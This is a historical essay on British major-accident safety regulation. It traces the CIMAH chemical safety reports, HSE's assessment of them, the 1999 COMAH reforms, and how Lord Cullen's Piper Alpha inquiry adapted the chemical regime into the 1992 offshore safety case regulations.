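Governments had until 8 January 1984 to implement the directive, and Britain laid its regulations before Parliament on 18 December that year, more than eleven months late. The directive set different deadlines for new and existing sites.

| Duty | New sites | Existing sites |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | From the start of operation | 8 January 1985 at the latest |
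| Short declaration of the company's name, activity and substances | Not needed separately | 8 January 1985 |
| Full information, which in Britain meant the safety report | "A reasonable length of time" before starting | 8 July 1989 |

Existing sites therefore had until July 1989 to submit their reports, a year after the Piper Alpha fire. Prescott suspected that industry had obtained an extra six months, because one official document gave January 1989 and a reprint gave July. Bottomley explained that January was a misprint in the explanatory memorandum, and that the directive had given 8 July 1989 since its publication in 1982. Prescott still thought the wait was too long.

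The long deadline did not apply to an existing plant if its owner altered it in a way likely to have important implications for major accident hazards. The directive treated the altered plant as new, so its report was due before it restarted. The exception was sensible, but it may have given companies a reason to postpone improvements or to describe large changes as small.

When Piper Alpha burned in July 1988, Britain had required safety reports by law for three and a half years, but most of the plants covered were older than the regulations and could still lawfully operate without one. Some companies probably finished early, since a report of this size takes time to write. The chemical regime came before the offshore one in law, but the dates don't show that it had a long record of completed reports by then.

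### Changes after Bhopal and the Sandoz fire

The Council of the European Communities first changed the quantities in *Council Directive 87/216/EEC of 19 March 1987 amending Directive 82/501/EEC* (1987). Williams attributes the changes to Bhopal, although the original directive had already required a review of the lists by January 1986. The Council cut the limit for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, from one tonne to 150 kilograms, and the limit for phosgene, another highly toxic gas, from 20 tonnes to 750 kilograms. It also added sulphur trioxide and reduced the process limit for sulphur dioxide from 1,000 tonnes to 250.

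The lower limit for methyl isocyanate brought in smaller users. A plant like the one at Bhopal, which held tens of tonnes, would already have needed a report under the original rules. Some other limits were relaxed. The limit for certain nickel and cobalt powders rose from 100 kilograms to a tonne, and the limit for ammonium nitrate fertiliser at storage sites doubled.

A minister explained in Hansard (1987) that the Council had notified the British government of the new directive on 24 March 1987, and that the government had 18 months from that date to comply. *The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 1988* (UK Government, 1988) came into force on 21 September 1988, three days before the deadline. The regulations are dated six weeks after Piper Alpha, but they implemented a decision made the year before.

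The second set of changes dealt with storage. In 1986 a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland washed chemicals into the Rhine and showed that a site used only for storage could cause serious pollution across borders. British MPs had already raised the subject after a warehouse containing about 70 tonnes of chemicals burned for six days in Sheffield in December 1984. Richard Caborn, a Sheffield MP, told the Commons that firefighters had no inventory, that about 100 of them had fallen ill, and that 31 schools had closed because of asbestos carried on the wind. According to the city's chief fire officer and planning department, the 1984 regulations would not have applied to the building.

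*Council Directive of 24 November 1988 amending Directive 82/501/EEC* extended the rules on storage. To implement it in Britain, the UK Government made regulations in November 1990, which came into force on 31 December. The amended storage schedule applied to whole categories of dangerous substances and mixtures as well as to named chemicals, so it was more likely to cover a warehouse with a varied stock. It is still doubtful whether it would have covered the Sheffield warehouse, since 70 tonnes was a modest amount and much of the harm came from asbestos.

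Britain amended the CIMAH regulations twice, in 1988 and 1990. Wilkinson dates the amendments to 1987 and 1988, which are the years of the European directives.

### A site with 100 tonnes of chlorine

A company might have kept 100 tonnes of liquid chlorine in tanks at a depot since before 1982, only receiving and dispatching it. The 1982 notification rules would require the company to tell HSE about the depot, because it holds more than 10 tonnes. If Britain's abandoned hazard survey had applied at ten times the notification quantity, the depot would just have qualified for that too.

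Under CIMAH as first made, the depot has only the general duty, because the threshold for a report from a storage site is 200 tonnes. If the same tanks feed a plant that uses the chlorine to make other chemicals, the threshold is 50 tonnes and the company must submit a report by July 1989. The 1987 directive then reduces the storage threshold to 75 tonnes, so the depot needs a report even if it only stores the chlorine. As a newly covered site, it has until March 1989 to make its short declaration and until March 1992 to supply the full information, 14 years after the Health and Safety Commission published its draft of the survey.

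The depot's report might contain the following. The headings are those Williams gives, and the details are invented for illustration.

| Part of the report | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Substance | 100 tonnes of chlorine, stored as a liquid under pressure; it turns into a heavy, toxic gas if it escapes; how staff detect it and neutralise it |
| Installation | Map and usual wind direction; two tanks, an unloading bay and connecting pipes; 12 people on site, four of them close to the tanks |
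| Management system | Who is in charge on each shift; how often staff inspect the hoses and valves; who must agree to any change in the pipework |
| Potential accidents | A hose breaks while a road tanker is unloading; a pipe corrodes; a vehicle hits a tank; staff overfill a tank |
| Precautions and emergency measures | Valves that close automatically, gas detectors and alarms; breathing equipment; the name of the person who can start the emergency plan and call the authorities |

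HSE could learn a good deal from this report. An inspector could see that unloading was the most delicate operation and ask when the company had last tested the automatic valves. But the company could list a broken hose as a possible accident and the valves as the precaution without showing that the valves were reliable enough.

A company that wanted to show this could add some simple arithmetic. Suppose the depot receives 100 deliveries a year, a hose breaks once in 10,000 deliveries, and the automatic valve fails to close one time in 100. The expected frequency of an uncontrolled release is then

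100 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 a year

or once in 10,000 years. The calculation treats the two failures as independent, so the true figure could be much higher if poor maintenance weakened both the hose and the valve. To complete the argument, the company would have to produce evidence for each number and explain why the result was acceptable so close to people's homes.

### How the reports came to be called safety cases

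The directive called the document a "notification" and regulation 7 required a "report", but the term "safety case" was also in use from the beginning. On the day the government laid the regulations before Parliament, Bottomley said in a written answer that the larger sites would have to submit "a written report, or safety case" (Hansard, 1984). In the debate two months later, Crouch told MPs that "Regulation 7 sets out the safety case", while Prescott called the documents "safety plans".

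Bottomley did not explain where the term "safety case" came from. HSE already licensed nuclear sites and would also enforce the new regulations, so its officials may have borrowed the term from their nuclear colleagues. A British minister was using it for a legally required document about chemical plants in December 1984, so it predates Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's inquiry.

The informal name may have made the reports sound more demanding than they were. Crouch said companies would have to confirm that they had appropriate safety controls at every stage, which describes the general duty at least as well as it describes the report. Williams, writing for chemical engineers in 1992, called the document a "safety report", which became the official term when new regulations replaced CIMAH in 1999.

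## What HSE did with the chemical safety reports

Nicholls, a junior employment minister, told MPs in January 1990 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) "assesses but does not approve" chemical companies' safety reports (Hansard (1990)). A company could run its plant while HSE read the report, and could usually keep running it even if HSE found the report inadequate. By contrast, a nuclear operator needed the inspectors' consent to restart a reactor, and they could withhold it if the safety case was weak.

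### How HSE judged a report

Welsh, an HSE assessor, wrote in *Assessment of the Predictive Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports* (1998) that HSE had no specific criteria for accepting or rejecting a CIMAH report. Assessors compared each report with Schedule 6 of the regulations, which listed the required contents, and looked for gross omissions or serious deficiencies. They also had internal guidelines. But HSE wrote the ones on accident analysis only after reading the first reports and seeing what companies had left out, so the first companies and their assessors didn't have them.

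Welsh describes the assessment as "a test of the evidence not the activity". If a company admitted in its report that its gas detectors covered only half the site, the report could still satisfy Schedule 6. It would have served its purpose if an inspector read it and went straight to the detectors.

If a report fell short, HSE could ask for more information or tell the company to submit the whole report again. An inspector could challenge the plant itself under the general duty in regulation 4, which required the company to show that it was operating safely. HSE also had its ordinary powers under the 1974 Act to order improvements or stop dangerous work. If HSE was satisfied, it sent the company a letter. According to an MP in Hansard (1991), the letter confirmed that HSE had examined the report, had carried out selective inspections based on it, and would refer to it in future inspections.

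Local inspectors and specialists from HSE's technology division examined each report together. In June 1988, about a year before most reports were due, HSE could not say how many sites came under the regulations, and none of its area offices had a group of inspectors who dealt only with chemicals (Hansard, 1988). By April 1990 the Merseyside office had seven trained inspectors responsible for the chemical industry, and HSE had no immediate plans to add more.

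### The backlog after July 1989

HSE had encouraged companies to spread out their submissions, but a substantial number arrived just before the deadline of 8 July 1989. Ministers gave these figures over the next few years.

| Date | Reports received | What HSE had done with them |
|---|---|---|
| August 1989 | 331 | Finished assessing 140; had not finished 191 |
| May 1991 | No new total given | Examined 325, of which 86 entirely satisfied Schedule 6 |
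| September 1992 | 668 | Judged 207 sufficient and 109 insufficient; was still assessing 352 |

The 1992 figures, from Hansard (1993), cover every report since April 1985. They are hard to reconcile with the 1991 figures, because HSE had supposedly examined 325 reports by May 1991 but had reached a verdict on only 316 by 16 months later. Either "examined" meant something less than a final verdict, or HSE had changed how it counted. For the same reason, the rise in satisfactory reports from 86 to 207 doesn't show how much the reports improved. Some companies had probably supplied missing information in the meantime, and "sufficient and suitable information" may have been an easier standard than "entirely satisfying" the schedule.

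There were many more reports than sites. In 1985 ministers expected about 250 sites to have to submit reports, but the regulations required a separate report for each hazardous installation, and BP submitted ten for one site in Hull. The total doubled after the 1989 deadline, probably partly because the amended regulations covered more storage sites. Ministers said that yearly figures would cost too much to compile.

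The backlog was worst in the east of Scotland, where HSE's office had 38 unfinished assessments in August 1989, compared with 30 in Merseyside. At the start of 1990, nearly a third of the east of Scotland office's factory inspectors below the rank of principal inspector were trainees. Nicholls called the backlog a "short-term peak" that HSE had expected and could handle with its existing staff. Three years later, HSE was still assessing more than half the reports it had received.

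HSE could take more than a year to assess a large report, as it did for Shell's complex at Stanlow in Cheshire. Shell submitted the first of four parts in March 1989 and the last on 7 July, the day before the deadline. HSE started reading in March 1989 and had not finished in April 1990, according to Hansard (1990). HSE also made 17 preventive inspections at the site in 1989, about twice as many as in any of the previous four years. The inspectors who visited had degrees in subjects such as chemistry and combustion. HSE had issued no enforcement notices to Shell Chemicals at Stanlow in five years.

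Ministers did not say how much staff time each report took. The closest figures relate to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH), which replaced CIMAH. In *Charging into COMAH*, an inspector's account, Scott (2000) mentions a plan to spend some 40 days assessing the main volume of one very large site's report. In *Industry Experience from the Pilot Exercise*, Hamilton estimates that BP spent about 70 working days writing two trial volumes for its Hull site in 1998. The equivalent CIMAH reports probably took less time, because COMAH required more.

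On 28 July 1989, Nicholls said that HSE had not taken legal proceedings against any company for breaching the duty to submit a safety report (Hansard (1989)). He was speaking only three weeks after the main deadline, so his statement is weak evidence of how HSE treated companies that stayed in breach. HSE would not name late companies unless it had served them with enforcement notices that had implications for public safety. In 1993 it also declined to name those whose reports had failed. Ministers gave no total for enforcement notices under CIMAH or for requests for more information.

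### What the early reports left out

HSE's assessors found similar faults in most of the early reports. According to Welsh, companies often dismissed the largest accidents as "non credible" without estimating how likely they were. They gave wrong quantities of chemicals, used mathematical models without identifying them or explaining their limits, and neglected harm to the environment. Few companies properly considered how a fire in one part of a site might spread to another.

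Many companies also assumed that their safety systems would never fail. If the operator of a chlorine depot assumes that its automatic valve always works, the worst accident in its report is a brief leak, and the county council plans only for that. If the valve sticks open, far more chlorine escapes and the plan covers too few streets. Welsh confirms that such omissions left gaps in emergency plans and in the information companies gave their neighbours.

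This is an assessor's account, and Welsh doesn't say how many reports had each fault. It fits HSE's published count, in which about a third of the reports with a verdict by September 1992 were inadequate. Welsh adds that by 1998 most companies had corrected these faults in their nine-year reviews, but many had missed the chance to include lessons from accidents and their own operating experience.

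The regulations also directed attention to the wrong parts of some sites. Ciba, a chemical company, had to report on its storage tanks of acrylamide, which could harm only the area close to the tank. Its tanks of methyl chloride and trimethylamine fell outside the rules, although they could explode and cause significant damage hundreds of metres away. *Positive and Negative Experience with the New COMAH Regime* (Beale, 2001) gives this example from inside the company. An assessor could have found nothing wrong with the acrylamide report without learning about the more dangerous tanks.

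### Errors in Malaysian reports

The most detailed published count of errors comes from Malaysia, which modelled its 1996 CIMAH regulations on Britain's and required similar contents in each report. Mustapha and Mohd Zain (2003), in *Safety Report*, checked 30 Malaysian reports against the list of required contents and found 599 errors or omissions, about 20 in each report.

| Part of the report | Errors or omissions |
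|---|---|
| Risk assessment of possible major accidents | 286 |
| Installation | 182 |
| Management system | 92 |
| Hazardous substances | 39 |

The most common fault, found in 23 of the 30 reports, was a site plan that did not show how much of the hazardous substance was there. Twenty reports did not justify assumptions in their risk assessment.

Malaysia had tried to prevent such mistakes by requiring a registered consultant, known as a "competent person", to approve each report before the regulator reviewed it. Britain had no such step. The review suggests that this private approval did not guarantee even a complete site plan. But the total counts a map without a scale the same as a missing accident scenario, and it depends on how many items were on the reviewers' checklist. Mustapha and Mohd Zain note that some of the same errors were common in British reports, but their figures can't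 show how common.

### A release from an assessed plant

On 7 December 1991, a reactor at International Biosynthetics, a factory near Widnes in north-west England, released more than three tonnes of chemicals. The wind carried the cloud four kilometres. 35 people went to hospital, and all left after observation. The company had submitted a safety report the year before. HSE's *Release of Chemicals from International Biosynthetics Ltd* (1993), the official investigation, found that HSE had been satisfied with the procedures in the company's report and had sent a team to check that the company was following them.

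In July 1991 the factory started making a new product. HSE had already finished its assessment and did not inspect the installation again before the accident. When the company studied the hazards of the new process, one of its engineers calculated that the reaction would give off some heat, but the study team rejected the figure because it was theoretical and trials had not shown a problem. Six production batches then overheated. The company blamed most of these incidents on faulty valves or cooling and did not revisit its hazard study. In the last batch, unexpected water in the reactor set off a runaway reaction.

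HSE was investigating a plant it had assessed itself, so it had a reason to blame the company. Even so, its account shows the limits of assessing a plant once. The company could have had sound procedures in 1990 and still have misjudged a new reaction in 1991. As with the by-pass pipe at Flixborough, somebody had to reconsider the safety of the plant when it changed. A magistrates' court fined the company a total of £4,000 under the 1974 Act.

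### What COMAH changed in 1999

To prepare for COMAH, HSE set up a project to write assessment criteria and procedures. Its choices show what officials thought had been missing under CIMAH. *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports*, Britton's 1998 HSE account, describes most of the changes below.

| | CIMAH | COMAH |
|---|---|---|
| What the report covered | Each hazardous installation | The whole site |
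| What the company had to do in it | Describe its hazards and precautions | Also demonstrate that it had taken all the measures necessary |
| How HSE judged it | Internal guidelines, no criteria for acceptance or rejection | Published criteria |
| HSE's duty after reading it | None comparable | Send the company its conclusions, and prohibit operation if the safety measures were seriously deficient |
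| When a new site could start | No need to wait for HSE's conclusions | Only after receiving the conclusions |
| Who could read the report | HSE, in confidence | Anyone, apart from material withheld for commercial or security reasons |

Many of these changes came from a 1996 European directive, which HSE had helped to shape. Environmental agencies became joint regulators with HSE. Ministers also decided to charge companies for assessment, at £102 an hour in England and Wales, although the Health and Safety Commission had opposed charging. The published criteria are better evidence of HSE's own views, because HSE decided to write them and tested them on four volunteer companies first.

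The duty to demonstrate made the most difference to companies and brought the report much closer to a safety case. Scott explains that a company could simply describe its precautions under CIMAH, but under COMAH it also had to justify why it had chosen them and explain how they would work. The chlorine depot, for example, could no longer just list its automatic valve as a precaution. Britton interpreted "demonstrate" as making the case, rather than proving it beyond doubt.

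COMAH still did not require HSE to approve the reports. An existing site could continue to operate without HSE's acceptance, and a new site had to wait only until HSE sent its conclusions, even if they were unfavourable. Scott describes a storage company that submitted a seriously deficient report for a new plant in July 1999. Because sending their conclusions would end the wait, the inspectors arranged to inspect the plant at the same time, so that they could prohibit operation if necessary. They found that the worst faults were in the document, and the company started the plant after receiving a 14-page letter of criticism.

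Companies used to CIMAH found the new standard difficult. Assessors judged all four trial reports weak at demonstrating safety. Britton (2003) reported in *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports* that HSE and the environmental agencies then sent back up to 30% of the first official reports for more work. Some people quoted 40%, but Scott (2001), in *Moving Forward from Assessment to Inspection*, called that figure misleading because a few companies had submitted many volumes with the same fault. In early 2001, inspectors covering Wales and parts of western England returned 13 of 52 reports. Britton and Scott both worked for HSE, but they had little reason to exaggerate figures that embarrassed the regulator as well as the companies. Britton stressed that a returned report did not mean the site was unsafe.

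### Whether the reports were just paperwork

The complaint that safety reports were paperwork is best documented for COMAH. A safety manager at the chemical company Hickson & Welch and an official of the industry's trade association wrote in *"Demonstration" Under COMAH* (Patterson and Berentzen, 2001) that the company's safety department had spent about half its effort in 2000 on one site's report. They believed that ordinary safety work across the industry was suffering as a result.

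They imagine a phosgene plant whose operator has satisfactory inspection reports for its pressure vessel. An assessor could still ask which standard the designers had used, how that standard compared with the latest one, who had reassessed the vessel, and how the company knew that this person was competent. Each question is reasonable, but answering all of them may not make the vessel any safer. They also say that regulators who served notices over poor reports generally demanded changes to the report rather than to the plant.

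Patterson and Berentzen identify a real problem with asking companies to demonstrate safety, because the law doesn't define when a company has answered enough questions. They did represent companies that were paying for the work, and a site's first COMAH report was bound to take more effort than later revisions. CIMAH placed a smaller burden on companies, though Hamilton recalled that introducing it took both industry and HSE a lot of time.

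The usual reply is that companies learn about their plants by writing the reports. Wilkinson mentions emerging evidence that some operators found, while preparing COMAH reports and before HSE had looked at them, that they could keep smaller stocks of hazardous substances. Beale gives the more specific example of Ciba, which discovered that staff were not properly carrying out some maintenance on safety-critical equipment, and that some older plants no longer met the design standards for new ones.

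These accounts come from a regulator and a company, and both concern COMAH. The evidence for CIMAH is weaker. Welsh found that many companies with poor reports had already done detailed safety studies, sometimes with full risk calculations, but left them out of the reports. Those companies can't have learned much from writing a less informative summary of what they already knew. Others dismissed the largest accidents without analysing them, so they missed what they might have learned. Companies probably learn more when they have to explain why their precautions are good enough, and CIMAH did not clearly require that in the report.

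Scott (2001) concluded that inspections were more likely than assessments of reports to prevent major accidents, while acknowledging that a couple of cases could not prove it. In one case, at a site that had not yet submitted its COMAH report, escaping gas caught fire and burned two contract welders. The company had a computer-based maintenance system that would have looked thorough in a report, but nobody had maintained a valve meant to isolate the pipework, and it would not close. Someone had even written on the work permit for the job that the valve was "passing gas".

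## How the chemical rules became the model for offshore safety cases

CIMAH did not apply offshore, so Piper Alpha needed no CIMAH safety report, however much oil or gas the platform held. An onshore terminal such as Flotta, in Orkney, which received Piper's oil through a 127-mile pipeline, needed a report if its stock was large enough. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management*, puts the oil in that pipeline at about 70,000 tonnes and the gas in the pipeline between Piper and the Tartan platform at 450 tonnes. That amount of gas was more than twice the CIMAH limit for flammable gas in an onshore process plant. The comparison is rough because the gas lay along 11.5 miles of pipe, but the quantities offshore were clearly large enough to matter.

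The Seveso Directive exempted extraction, so European law did not oblige Britain to include platforms. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) also attributes their exclusion to British law, because the government had applied only selected parts of the 1974 Act offshore, without the regulations made under it. Ministers could still have written an offshore equivalent of CIMAH, but a different department regulated platforms and had its own rules.

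### Offshore rules before Piper Alpha

In 1964, when companies wanted to look for gas under the North Sea, the government copied its licences almost word for word from onshore petroleum regulations of 1935. Licensed companies had to obey the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to follow the Institute of Petroleum's code of practice, which had no legal force. The licence did not bind the contractors who did much of the work. The minister could punish a breach only by revoking the licence, which would usually have been far too severe, whereas breaking a nuclear licence condition was already a crime.

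In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank and 13 men died. The official inquiry, which lacked formal powers, called for a legally binding code with credible penalties. Its members also warned that in such a large and complex industry "generalisations could well be both inapt and dangerous". Paterson points out that a detailed code would consist of such generalisations.

Parliament passed the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act in 1971. Barrell (1992) writes in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it gave each installation a manager with powers like those of a ship's master. Barrell had worked on HSE's chemical hazard survey and by 1992 ran its Offshore Safety Division. Ministers put the technical detail in regulations so that they could change it quickly as technology developed, but they did not complete all eleven sets until 1980. The first on general working safety appeared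 in 1976, the year Piper began producing oil, and the regulator later admitted that it had prepared them "hurriedly". The last dealt with well control, or preventing oil and gas from bursting out of a well. By then several of the largest platforms in the North Sea were running.

Meanwhile, onshore law was moving away from detailed rules, on the advice of the Robens committee. In 1977 the government extended the general duties of the 1974 Act to offshore installations but kept the prescriptive rules under the 1971 Act. The Department of Energy's Petroleum Engineering Division enforced both, acting as HSE's agent for the 1974 Act. Whichever department was responsible for offshore safety had always also been responsible for licensing companies to find and produce oil.

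### The Burgoyne committee

An oil well blew out in Norwegian waters in 1977. In September 1978 the UK government appointed a committee, chaired by the independent safety consultant J. H. Burgoyne, to examine the department's offshore safety regulations. The committee met 40 times, made 14 visits to offshore and onshore sites, and finished in January 1980 with 62 recommendations (Hansard, 1980).

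Three government bodies then shared responsibility for offshore safety, and everyone on the committee wanted one of them to take the lead. Six of the eight members chose the Petroleum Engineering Division. The six included two consultants to the oil industry and the managing director of Lloyd's Register. Lloyd's Register certified platforms for the department, and the committee's task included assessing the certifiers. The two trade union members, R. Lyons and J. Miller, dissented and chose HSE. Paterson quotes their concern about the "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" between the division and the industry.

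The government sided with the majority. Hamish Gray, the energy minister, defended the decision in the Commons, arguing that platforms were unlike anything on land. They had to survive once-in-a-century storms, and some of their equipment ran at pressures above 5,000 pounds per square inch. Machinery that would be spread out on a land site was packed close together, and the crew lived on top of it. Inspectors had to understand all this, and they often needed advice from geologists and reservoir engineers, who were scarce and also needed for the department's own work on oil fields. Gray thought it dangerous to separate knowledge of the oil field from responsibility for safety. He added that rail, sea and air transport also had their own safety arrangements.

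David Owen, for the Labour opposition, replied that inspectors would not lose their expertise by moving to HSE. The nuclear inspectorate had already made that move. Owen said that inspectors in the Department of Energy also had "to get as much oil ashore as possible", and that safety might come second. Norway had transferred offshore safety from its energy ministry to its labour ministry at the end of 1978. According to Owen, an operator with experience in both countries' waters had told the committee that the Norwegian inspectors were much tougher. The majority had the impression that the Norwegians enforced their rules "more rigidly and less knowledgeably", which often cost operators time and money. In its evidence, Shell praised the British inspectorate for having "grown up with the offshore industry", which Owen took as a warning.

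In 1959, ministers had justified exempting the UK Atomic Energy Authority from nuclear licensing by citing a shortage of experts. The argument was weaker in 1980, because HSE could have taken over the existing offshore inspectors as a group. Gray's point about the geologists and reservoir engineers, who would have had to stay behind, was stronger. But HSE could have consulted them, as the Labour MP Tam Dalyell suggested during the debate.

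The division effectively took charge of offshore safety on 16 February 1981, with four inspectors on loan from HSE, according to Hansard (1981). Under the new arrangements, it had to take its proposals through HSE's management board to the Health and Safety Commission, which advised the energy secretary on offshore safety law. The same Commission had published the draft chemical hazard survey in 1978, so the people writing offshore rules had some connection to the chemical ones. Some of Burgoyne's recommendations concerned safety assessments during the design and construction of platforms, but the committee had split over who should regulate, and that dispute took up much of the debate.

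### What the Piper Alpha inquiry found

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha started equipment on which maintenance was unfinished. The platform's permit-to-work system was meant to tell each shift which equipment was out of use, but the information did not reach them. Gas escaped and exploded. The blast disabled emergency systems, including the fire controls, and two connected platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping oil and gas that fed the fires. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992) records that the dead included two rescuers.

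Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to The National Archives' *Piper Alpha Public Inquiry*, it sat in Aberdeen for 180 days between November 1988 and February 1990 and could summon witnesses under regulations made after the 1971 Act. One of its three expert assessors, the Loughborough chemical engineer Frank Lees, knew the chemical regime well and had written about the hazard survey and the Canvey studies. The separate technical investigation was less independent, because its leader, James Petrie, was director of safety in the Petroleum Engineering Division, which had inspected the platform.

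Department of Energy inspectors visited Piper in June 1987 and June 1988, the second time just weeks before the fire. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Lord Cullen's view that their findings contrasted strikingly with the evidence at the inquiry. He called the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. He also criticised the operator, Occidental, for its superficial attitude to the risk of a major emergency. *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience* adds that there was considerable evidence that the platform's hazards had been "neither understood" nor properly evaluated.

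The walls between Piper's modules illustrate the problem. Sylvester-Evans describes firewalls specified to withstand a fire for four and a half or six hours but with no rating for the pressure of an explosion. Such a wall could pass a fire-resistance test and still be useless if the explosion came first. Paterson says Lord Cullen thought prescriptive rules were poorly suited to risks that arise when components affect one another, and worried that such rules encouraged companies to focus on complying instead of assessing their own workplaces.

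### Why Lord Cullen turned to the chemical rules

In a public lecture, *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Lord Cullen (1996) explained his thinking about safety law by comparing two accidents. In 1862, a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, a new law required two exits from every seam. A single precise rule suited that accident but not Flixborough, because major accidents of that sort often happen when several things go wrong together, and the same combination is unlikely to occur again. A ban on badly supported by-pass pipes would have done little to protect the next chemical plant. Lord Cullen preferred to make the operator look for its own hazards and control them.

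Chapter 17 of the inquiry report, on safety assessment, applied this approach to platforms. Each operator would carry out a "formal safety assessment", searching systematically for hazards and showing how it would minimise the risks, with numerical estimates where necessary. The operator would put the results in a safety case and keep revising it as a "living document". The report's first recommendation, reproduced in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require each operator to submit "a Safety Case in respect of each of its installations".

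CIMAH was the explicit starting point for offshore safety cases. Mansfield writes in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* that the inquiry report indicates a safety case's contents should broadly follow CIMAH's regulation 7. Mansfield worked for the Safety and Reliability Directorate, which had carried out the Canvey study. In 1996, Lord Cullen called regulation 7 "the model" for making operators demonstrate that they had identified and were managing their significant risks. He linked it to what the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards had called "supervised self-regulation" in 1979.

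Lord Cullen and HSE described this model differently. In the lecture, Lord Cullen said a CIMAH safety case had to demonstrate that the company had identified its major hazards and provided adequate controls. Barrell, who was defending stricter offshore rules, wrote that CIMAH reports were "merely required to give certain information". Barrell's description is closer to the wording of regulation 7, while Lord Cullen's also covers the separate general duty to prove that the site was safe. Lord Cullen's description implies that the offshore case was an existing chemical requirement with additions, whereas Barrell's implies that the duty to argue for safety within the document was new.

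Lord Cullen wanted to keep some prescriptive rules. Paterson fairly describes the reform as abandoning the idea that government could write a comprehensive code for the industry, but some detailed requirements stayed. In 1989, before the inquiry had reported, the government made regulations requiring emergency shutdown valves on pipelines to platforms. This duty was strict, so an operator could not avoid it by arguing that the valves cost too much. There was a good case for leaving operators no choice, because two neighbouring platforms had fed the fire on Piper.

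### Whether nuclear licensing was also a model

Nuclear licensing did come up in the argument about offshore safety in 1980, when Owen cited the nuclear inspectorate's move into HSE as a precedent for moving the offshore inspectors. The point concerned who should regulate, not nuclear safety cases. When HSE took over in 1991, it had the offshore inspectors as well as the nuclear and chemical ones. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, said that the government had accepted Burgoyne's majority view "on balance" in 1980, and that Lord Cullen, also on balance, had now come down on the other side (Hansard, 1990).

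Lord Cullen treated nuclear licensing as a different type of control from the CIMAH report. In the 1996 lecture, he said that licensing was rare in Britain and suited activities whose hazards, or perceived hazards, were so great that nothing else would do. He said it placed a heavy burden on the licensing body, which had to invest in expertise, and he called the threat to remove a licence "a somewhat blunt instrument". He also recalled the Advisory Committee's objection that strongly interventionist licensing tended to shift responsibility from the operator to the regulator and discourage innovation. The committee's 1979 report included both this objection and model licence conditions for chemical plants, so the committee evidently saw some use in the conditions but did not want the regulator to take over decisions about safety.

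In one important respect, however, the offshore regime was closer to nuclear licensing than to CIMAH, because HSE had to accept an operator's safety case before the installation could lawfully operate. Lord Cullen said he recommended this because of the particular hazards offshore. Barrell added that it would be inconsistent to require a demonstration of safety and then decline to judge it. Neither gave nuclear practice as the reason. HSE's long experience of nuclear permissions may have made acceptance seem workable, but the similarity alone doesn't show that Lord Cullen copied nuclear licensing.

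The Advisory Committee's objection to licensing also applied to acceptance, since an operator might treat a letter from HSE as proof that its platform was safe. Lord Cullen answered that the regulator could not take over the daily management of safety, which stayed with the operator. The 1992 regulations reinforced this by requiring an operator to follow the health and safety procedures described in its own safety case. An operator that did not could be prosecuted.

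### The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992

Wakeham published the inquiry report on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990), and the government accepted all 106 recommendations. HSE set up its Offshore Safety Division in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later it had 226, of whom 108 were inspectors, and it hoped to have about 400 by April 1994. Its annual budget was due to rise from £13 million to £35 million over four years. The Offshore Safety Act of March 1992 gave HSE its own power to enforce offshore law and allowed ministers to replace the old regulations.

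The Health and Safety Commission had published draft safety case regulations in February 1992 and received more than 100 responses. Some critics objected that formal acceptance went further than CIMAH. Others thought the draft relied too heavily on quantified risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents might happen and how many people they might harm. Barrell agreed that nobody should apply the technique mechanically or use it in place of engineering judgment, but thought it helped managers compare risks and decide which to address first.

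The industry also disputed the "temporary safe refuge", a protected place where the crew could gather, follow the progress of a fire and decide whether to leave. Some companies said Lord Cullen's idea suited large platforms like Piper but made less sense for small or usually unmanned ones. Barrell replied that operators could propose a refuge to suit the installation, but would still have to meet minimum standards. These standards could conflict with the ordinary test of reasonable practicability. Suppose the standard allowed a refuge to fail once in 1,000 years. A refuge likely to fail once in 900 years would have to be improved, even if the improvement cost far more than the benefit. One likely to fail once in 1,100 years would meet the standard, but the operator would still have to make any cheap improvement. Mansfield expected companies to satisfy both tests in most cases.

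Ministers made the regulations in November 1992. According to HSE, they took effect on 31 May 1993, with some transitional arrangements. The table compares the resulting regime with CIMAH as it then stood.

| | CIMAH | Offshore regime |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the document | The company running the site | The operator or owner of the installation |
| Major accident hazards | Describe the possible accidents and the precautions | Demonstrate that all have been identified and that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable |
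| Safety management system | Describe it | Demonstrate that it is adequate to ensure compliance with the law, and arrange audits |
| Quantified risk assessment | Not clearly required | Expected, particularly for the refuge |
| Temporary refuge | No equivalent | Show that shelter, escape and rescue arrangements are adequate |
| Regulator's decision | HSE assessed the report without accepting or rejecting it | HSE had to accept the case before operation |
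| Later versions | Periodic updates | Resubmission every three years and acceptance of any material change |
| Following the document | No specific duty in regulation 7 | A criminal offence not to follow the procedures in the case |

Much of the basic structure came from CIMAH, as the rows on hazards and management show. Both regimes also made the company responsible for the analysis. The additions mostly reflect the circumstances of the people at risk. A chemical site's report had to deal with the public as well as the workforce, and most people could escape an accident by moving away. An offshore crew might be hundreds of miles from land, and Mansfield estimates that each worker spent about 4,000 hours a year exposed to the installation's hazards, compared with 2,000 onshore. At the same risk per hour, the offshore worker would face twice the annual risk. In 1980, Gray had used the cramped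 layout and the crew living above the machinery to argue for a separate regulator. By 1992, HSE was using the same facts to justify demanding more from platforms than from chemical sites.

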